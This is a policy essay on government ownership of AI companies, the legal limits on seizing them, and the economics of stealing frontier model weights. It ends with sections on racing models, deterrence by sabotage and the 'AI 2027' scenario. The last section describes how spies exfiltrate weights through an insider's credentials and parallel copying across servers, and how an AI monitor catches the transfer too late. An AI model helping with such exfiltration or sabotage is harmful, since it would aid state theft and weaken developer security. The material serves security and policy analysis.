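The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other equipment, large models or advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objected that this covers a huge number of companies. The $7 trillion estimate supports the objection, because it implies that the companies covered are worth $14 trillion in total, while investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, whereas AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself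 up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

Raising money would also become more expensive, because the fund would get a free share for every new one a company issued. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half-owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. It is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. Frontier developers depend on such fundraising, so the rule would push them towards borrowing.

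In August the bill was still in the Senate Finance Committee with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then have a majority, but some of them are working on a different bill, which would give the state control of AI companies without ownership. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that this bill would require AI companies to get a permit to work on advanced models and would give a new federal department full access to their facilities.

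### Republican interest in a stake

On 5 June Trump told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had been suggesting government ownership to officials since early 2025. Industry sources expected a donation of 1% to 5% of equity. On 2 July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the higher figure, which would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. A person close to Anthropic said the company was not discussing a stake.

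Republicans have not agreed on what the public would receive. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts (investment accounts for children). Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but by June 2026 none existed, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted to force companies to hand over half their shares. Officials also discussed a share of profits, which could come without voting rights.

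Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) portrays OpenAI's offer as a payment to stop Trump attacking AI companies. The timing gives this some support, since on 2 July OpenAI was still waiting for the White House to approve the full release of GPT-5.6. But Altman had raised the idea long before then, and OpenAI had its own reasons to make the offer, since a small gift before it sells shares to the public would cost it relatively little and win political goodwill.

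### Ackerman's call for confiscation

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take over the AI companies without paying for them. He writes that their owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". Some of the companies' own researchers say that AI might kill everyone, and Ackerman thinks a few rich men should not control such a technology. He proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them.

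The proposals differ in what they would transfer:

| Proposal | Shares | Profits | Votes | Control of the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | 50% | 50% | Through the board |
| Donated stake | Perhaps 1% to 5% | The same small part | Undecided | None |
| Profit-sharing | None | An agreed part | None | None |
| Ackerman's nationalisation | All | All | All | Direct |
| Permit bill | None | None | None | Permission to work on advanced models |

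### Buying, bargaining and taking

The government could buy shares from willing sellers, but it would need money from Congress. Half of OpenAI would cost $426 billion at the March valuation. Britain has chosen a much cheaper approach, a £500 million fund that invests in domestic AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). That is enough to help new companies but not to buy control of a frontier developer. An AI policy specialist told Nolan that even if OpenAI gave the government shares for free, the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold them.

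A company can also give up shares in return for support. In 2025 the government took about a tenth of Intel, a struggling chipmaker, in return for $8.9 billion of funding already meant for the company. The government also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company, as IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) notes. The golden share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad, but gives the government no share of the profits. A similar share in an AI developer could give officials a say over its models at almost no cost.

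The law on government loans made in exchange for shares is unsettled. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded nearly 80% of the company in return. A trial judge later ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

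If the owners refuse, Congress can authorise the government to take their property. The Fifth Amendment requires a public use, which courts interpret broadly, and "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Taking half of OpenAI would therefore cost about as much as buying half. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would be unconstitutional.

Sanders's bill also offers no compensation, but it calls the transfer a tax, and courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that shares are private property and that taking half a business is still confiscation. A 2015 Supreme Court decision helps his argument, because the court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over.

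Sanders's bill would affect owners in much the same way as taking their existing shares, though his defenders could reply that it only makes companies issue new ones. Owners could also challenge the bill under the rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax, such as one on property, among the states by population. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, which would avoid the rule, but the amount depends on who owns the company and not on how much AI it sells. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax quite like this one, but Somin's side has the stronger argument.

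### Why a president can't seize a company alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying the army needed the steel. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected giving the president such a power in 1947. The court held that his authority as commander-in-chief did not permit the seizure either.

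The usual test now comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. A president who seized OpenAI today would have no statute to rely on. The Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, so the current Act would not give Ackerman what he wants. Paying compensation would not solve the problem, because a president also needs legal authority to take the property.

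### Public return and democratic control

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers built their models from humanity's books, art and code, mostly without permission, so the public should share the proceeds. He compares his proposed fund to Alaska's, which pays residents from oil revenue. But Alaska owned much of the land that produced the oil, while the American government does not own the world's books, and many of their authors are not American. Sanders has a better argument if AI moves income from workers to shareholders, because the public would then need some of that income back.

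Congress could raise revenue through ordinary taxes instead of taking shares in AI companies. Adam Thierer recommends broad-based taxes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One advantage of shares over a tax on profits is that they can gain value while a company is still losing money. A public fund could get that benefit from non-voting shares.

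Sanders wants the votes because they would let the public block harmful decisions. A board can act faster than Congress and deal with matters no law anticipated, such as whether to delay a particular model. But the government would then profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. If withdrawing a dangerous model reduced every citizen's yearly payment, a president might hesitate to do it before an election.

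### Would the state protect the technology better?

Supporters of nationalisation can argue that the state would protect advanced AI from theft better than companies can. Anthropic has admitted that it can't stop the most capable state hackers, while the government has classified buildings, vetted staff and intelligence about foreign spies.

Owning shares in AI developers would not make their technology more secure, and the government can help them protect it without owning anything. The government's own record of protecting secrets is also mixed. Klaus Fuchs passed designs for the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and hackers published the NSA's tool for attacking Windows. A single national project would put everything in one place for spies to target, and many of the foreign-born researchers who now work on AI could not get the necessary clearances.

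### Who would control the owner?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that he feared a future closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to *The Terminator*, meaning one in which a government uses AI to monitor people and distort what they read. State ownership would make this easier, because a private developer can refuse a government's request. If the public fund had held half of Anthropic's votes in February 2026, officials could have tried to use the board to remove the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

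Sanders's bill has some protection against this. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, publish their votes and be removable only for misconduct or neglect. But the Supreme Court has weakened such job protections since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss them anyway. Sanders can fairly reply that a handful of billionaires are not accountable to voters either. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* also warns about the billionaires' power but rejects his solution. Courts and competitors can at least restrain a private company, while a government that owned the leading developers would also command the police and the army.

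Thierer's main objection is that state ownership would damage competition. He thinks officials would decide which companies to support and which technical ideas to pursue, instead of letting companies find out what works by trying it. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the fund would still have a conflict of interest. If it owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would gain little when one took customers from the other, and could lose money if they cut prices to compete. The objection is much weaker against a 5% stake without votes, though officials might still favour a company that had given the state a stake over a competitor that had refused.

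### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could handle the technology or protect it from China. He did not think the project required formal nationalisation, and expected companies to join more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

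Some of this has happened. The government tests models before release, has stopped one from being sold, and has reportedly asked two developers to coordinate their cryptography research with the NSA. Anthropic's admission about its security supports his view that companies can't protect the technology alone. But frontier developers still compete, raise private money and own their models. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, uses AI for scientific research and has not merged the companies.

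Aschenbrenner did not foresee that the Pentagon would exclude a leading developer instead of drawing it into a national project. He also expected the state to step in to win a race against China, whereas Sanders and Trump mostly talk about their stake proposals as a way to share wealth. His deadline has not passed, and a serious theft of model weights could still lead Congress to create the kind of project he described.

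## Why take rather than build, and what it costs the developer

Anyone tempted to steal an AI model may also be able to build one. The choice depends on what each option costs, how likely it is to succeed and how long the result stays useful.

### When taking pays better than building

Suppose a company that is a year behind the frontier can either train a better model or steal one. If it cares only about money, it will steal when:

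p × V − C − q × F > B − K

On the left, p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is what the stolen model would be worth to the company, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty. On the right, B is the value of the model the company would build and K is the cost of building it.

In an invented example, a company can either try to steal a rival's AI model or build its own. A 30% chance of stealing a model worth $2,000 million is worth $600 million. The attempt costs $50 million, and a 20% chance of a $500 million penalty costs another $100 million on average, which leaves $450 million. A model the company built itself would be worth more, $2,400 million, because its engineers would understand it and could improve it. Building it would cost $2,000 million, which leaves $400 million, so the company chooses to steal.

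| Change to the example | Net gain from taking | Net gain from building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450 million | $400 million | Take |
| The stolen model becomes outdated sooner and loses a fifth of its value | $330 million | $400 million | Build |
| Both models lose a fifth of their value | $330 million | −$80 million | Take |
| A chip shortage halves what either model can earn | $150 million | −$800 million | Take |
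| The penalty doubles | $350 million | $400 million | Build |

Faster obsolescence deters theft only if building a model gives the company something that outlasts it, such as a team that can train the next one. Otherwise, the model it built loses value as quickly as a stolen one, and the company has spent $2 billion on it.

A chip shortage makes a stolen model less useful, but it hinders building a model even more. Export controls on chips can therefore reduce what a thief gains while making theft more attractive compared with building.

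Doubling the chance of punishment would have the same effect as doubling the penalty. Either deters theft only if the punishment falls on whoever ordered it, so Ding's prison sentence would matter little to a government that wanted Google's files. Better security lowers p, the chance that the theft succeeds. If p fell from 30% to 25%, the gain from taking would fall to $350 million and the company would build instead.

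Many companies can both copy a model and build their own. Those accused of copying Claude also train their own models, so copying is worthwhile for them whenever the left side of the inequality is above zero. Distillation is cheap to attempt and likely to yield something, and Anthropic says it gives competitors new abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. A government may also value a model for reasons unrelated to sales, which makes V much harder to estimate.

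### How quickly a stolen model loses value

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, work that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year. Estimates vary with the task and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a range of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on a harder one. All these figures are for the cost of using a model, not training it.

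A rival can also wait for a comparable open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If a thief needed eight months to steal a model and get it working, the theft might gain only four months over waiting. The advantage could last longer, because a small model that matches the frontier on tests may still be worse at long tasks.

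Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of reaching the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The newest models are therefore the most tempting to steal, and a thief has to use them quickly.

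### What a thief could do with China's chips

Chips limit what a Chinese thief could do with a stolen model. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

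The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. The article argues for keeping export controls. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

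Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use imported chips and rent computers abroad. Running a stolen model would also take far less computing power than building a new one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A model of 4 terabytes would need at least 50 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold its weights. By that rough measure, the site could hold about 1,600 copies. That would be plenty for an intelligence service searching for software flaws, though not enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

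The thief would also have to adapt the model to Chinese chips or get enough Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer to train on Western chips for at least a few more years.

A developer with few chips may gain more from taking a training method than from taking weights, because halving the computing needed to train a new model helps training as much as doubling the number of chips.

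### How copying affects research

Copying lowers the return on research by shortening the time in which a developer can profit from it alone. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research that earns $100 million a month for 15 months, until competitors catch up on their own. Its profit is $500 million. If a competitor copies the result after eight months and takes half the sales, the profit falls to $150 million. If the copy appears after five months, the developer only breaks even. A developer that expects copying sooner than that will not do the research.

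Some of what the developer loses goes to its customers, who get a similar product more cheaply. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that society benefits most from existing knowledge if everyone can use it, but that free use removes much of the reward for producing it.

Competition can also push a company to innovate faster. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that British industries with moderate competition produced more valuable patents than those with very little or a great deal. Anthropic's spending fits this finding better than the idea that copying discourages investment. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year while the company was accusing competitors of copying Claude millions of times. Nobody knows how much it would have spent without the copying. The threat may affect what developers publish, and how much of a model's reasoning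 they show customers, more than it affects their spending.

Government intervention can also reduce the return on research. After the Commerce Department's order stopped sales of Fable and Mythos, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the order would have a "chilling effect" on research and might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model. He expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but the controls lasted 18 days. OpenAI did hold back GPT-5.6 later that month, but at the White House's request.

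### Who pays for weak security

A developer bears only part of the loss if someone steals its model. Suppose the chance of theft in a given year is 10%, and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion. The other victims might include people the thief attacks with the model. Suppose also that a $150 million security measure would halve the chance of theft.

The measure saves the developer 5% of $1,000 million, or $50 million, which is too little to justify buying it. It is still worth buying for society as a whole, because it saves 5% of $5,000 million, or $250 million. The developer can make a sensible business decision and still spend far too little, because it leaves out the harm to others, which economists call an externality.

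Making developers pay for the damage would help, but no company can pay more than it has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the loss from an AI catastrophe. A government could instead require the security measure or pay for part of it. In the example, any subsidy above $100 million would be enough.

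Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. Deterrence raises the penalty a thief expects, and security lowers the chance that the theft succeeds. Using both makes sense because a state that expects no one to identify it has little reason to fear punishment.

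The more a developer is worth, the more it can lose from a theft. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it first sold shares to the public. If a theft led investors to lower that valuation by even 5%, the loss would be $70 billion, enough to justify very expensive security. But Anthropic could keep selling Claude after a theft, and the public might never hear about it, so the company's value could fall by much less than the harm to others.

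### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Nolan reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. Companies list many risks because a clear warning makes it harder for disappointed investors to sue. The prospectus is therefore a good guide to the losses Anthropic can imagine, but not to how likely it thinks each one is.

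Anthropic warns that others have tried to copy its models, including by querying them systematically, and may keep trying. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the consequences Anthropic lists: Claude could become harder to distinguish from other models, competitors could sell similar products for less, and copies could lack Anthropic's safety controls. The first two would reduce Anthropic's sales, but other people would bear much of the harm from unsafe copies. Anthropic also describes model weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies.

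Staff are another source of loss. According to Constantin, Anthropic warns that job applicants could use false identities and that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on its employees. Checks before hiring would not prevent that pressure.

Much of the rest concerns the American government. Zhou reports that Anthropic warns export controls like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. The company also admits that it has sometimes failed to comply with export rules and that outsiders have got around its controls. The Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins in court, and customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate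 regulatory action".

Any loss of sales would hurt Anthropic quickly because many of its costs are fixed. Mills puts its commitments to buy computing at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so an order that stopped Claude's sales for months would leave Anthropic paying for computers it could not use. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would help it survive a short interruption.

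Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the prospectus may omit the more specific risk that the government could seize control of the company for much less than it is worth. At the target valuation, half of Anthropic would cost $700 billion. But the founders' company holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a separate class of shares that elects most of the directors and also carries no right to profits.

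A government that took those two classes of shares could control Anthropic without buying the shares that entitle investors to its profits. The owners of the two classes would lose power but no income, so the market price of what was taken might be low. However, a court could decide that control of such a company is extremely valuable, and a president would still need a law authorising the seizure.

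### Speed and safety in a race

Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best models. According to Mills, it also warned that the models' abilities may develop faster than its safety measures. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this conflict between competition and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*, circulated in 2013 and published in 2016.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, or how much the teams would hate to see each other win.

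Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by d. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − d, which gives it a chance of about s − d of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to the follower. Overtaking is therefore better when s is greater than d / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses:

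s = d / e, or full safety if d is greater than e

If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In this model, a theft that helps the follower catch up raises the chance of disaster, even if the thief never misuses what it took.

Knowing more about the teams' abilities can have a similar effect. Suppose each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, both choose full safety, because the added risk of disaster outweighs the extra chance of winning. If each learns only its own ability, weak teams take risks to compensate, and the chance of disaster rises to 33%. If both also learn the other's ability, it rises to 42%, because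 teams that discover they are close cut corners to stay ahead.

Knowing more about a rival can sometimes reduce the danger. If e is 0.5 and abilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own ability, and 42% when each also knows the other's. A team that finds it is far ahead can be careful and still win. Spying on a competitor's progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close and how hostile the competitors are.

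A later model suggests that racing does not always call for regulation. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models developers that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and imitate whichever strategy pays better. When the prize is close and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk that an unsafe winner loses everything. If that risk is below about 33%, developers do better on average when they all work unsafely, because the benefits come sooner. Above about 78%, safe work spreads without regulation. Only between those figures do developers drift towards unsafe work when they would all be better off working safely.

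Han and colleagues' model includes only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also hurts the public, regulation makes sense at a much lower level of risk. Their result still shows that the case for slowing a race depends on how soon someone can win and how dangerous the shortcuts are.

Neither model fully explains Anthropic's behaviour. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic would not slow down alone and would lose to competitors unless it used AI to build better AI. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for competitors to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues would expect some caution from a developer with a lead, but a company may also care about safety for its own sake.

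### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage a rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly interfering with its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally bomb them. If states expect this response, they should be deterred from trying to win outright.

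Destroying a rival's training run could suit a state with too few chips to run a stolen model. Large data centres are also hard to hide. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and consider ways of inspecting each other's projects.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions whether a state could stop a rival's AI programme for long, and warns that attacks on a nuclear power's territory could start a much larger war. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may not know how close a rival is. Satellites might not reveal a breakthrough in training methods, so a state could attack too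 late, or attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states do not need perfect information to deter each other. That is reasonable for an open attempt at dominance, since its leaders could not be sure of keeping it secret. But nuclear deterrence mostly requires a state to retaliate after an attack, whereas this strategy requires it to attack first on uncertain evidence. Better security also complicates the strategy, because rivals may assume the worst if a developer's systems are too isolated for them to see its progress.

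No foreign state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier developer, and the order that shut down Fable and Mythos came from Anthropic's own government. This does not refute the prediction, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the most drastic attacks only when a rival is close to dominance.

### The theft in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, describes Chinese spies stealing the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The spies use an insider's credentials to access 25 servers and copy about 4% of the weights from each at the same time. Within two hours they have the whole file, about 2.5 terabytes.

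A strict limit on outgoing data would hinder this plan. If each server could send only 10 gigabytes a day, copying a 100-gigabyte piece would take ten days. However, an insider with enough authority might be able to lift the limit. In the scenario, an AI monitor detects the transfer, but too late to stop it.

The thieves' advantage is also short-lived. OpenBrain has much more computing power and develops a better model, Agent-3, the next month. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that has Agent-2, but they do little damage because China has already isolated many of its computers. In the scenario, as in the take-or-build model, limited chips and obsolescence reduce the value of stolen weights. The attacks' small effect is also a reason to doubt that sabotage would reliably deter anyone.

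Critics thought the forecast behind the scenario underestimated China. One commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion of a Huawei computing system, complained that the forecast almost ignored Chinese chip production. Apparently, one of the forecast's authors replied that Huawei's system was still about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could get, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much. They accepted that China might overtake the United States after 2030. Epoch AI's estimates support the forecast for 2027 but do not settle what happens after 2028.

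In December 2025, the scenario's team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model did. Early in 2026, the team judged that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025, based on the predictions it could measure. That spring, it moved its forecasts earlier again. These revisions concern how fast AI improves and don't address whether a state would try to steal it.

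In the scenario, the leading company is working towards SL3 and has little defence against states, an assumption that has held up well. The scenario sets the theft in February 2027, so that part remains a prediction.
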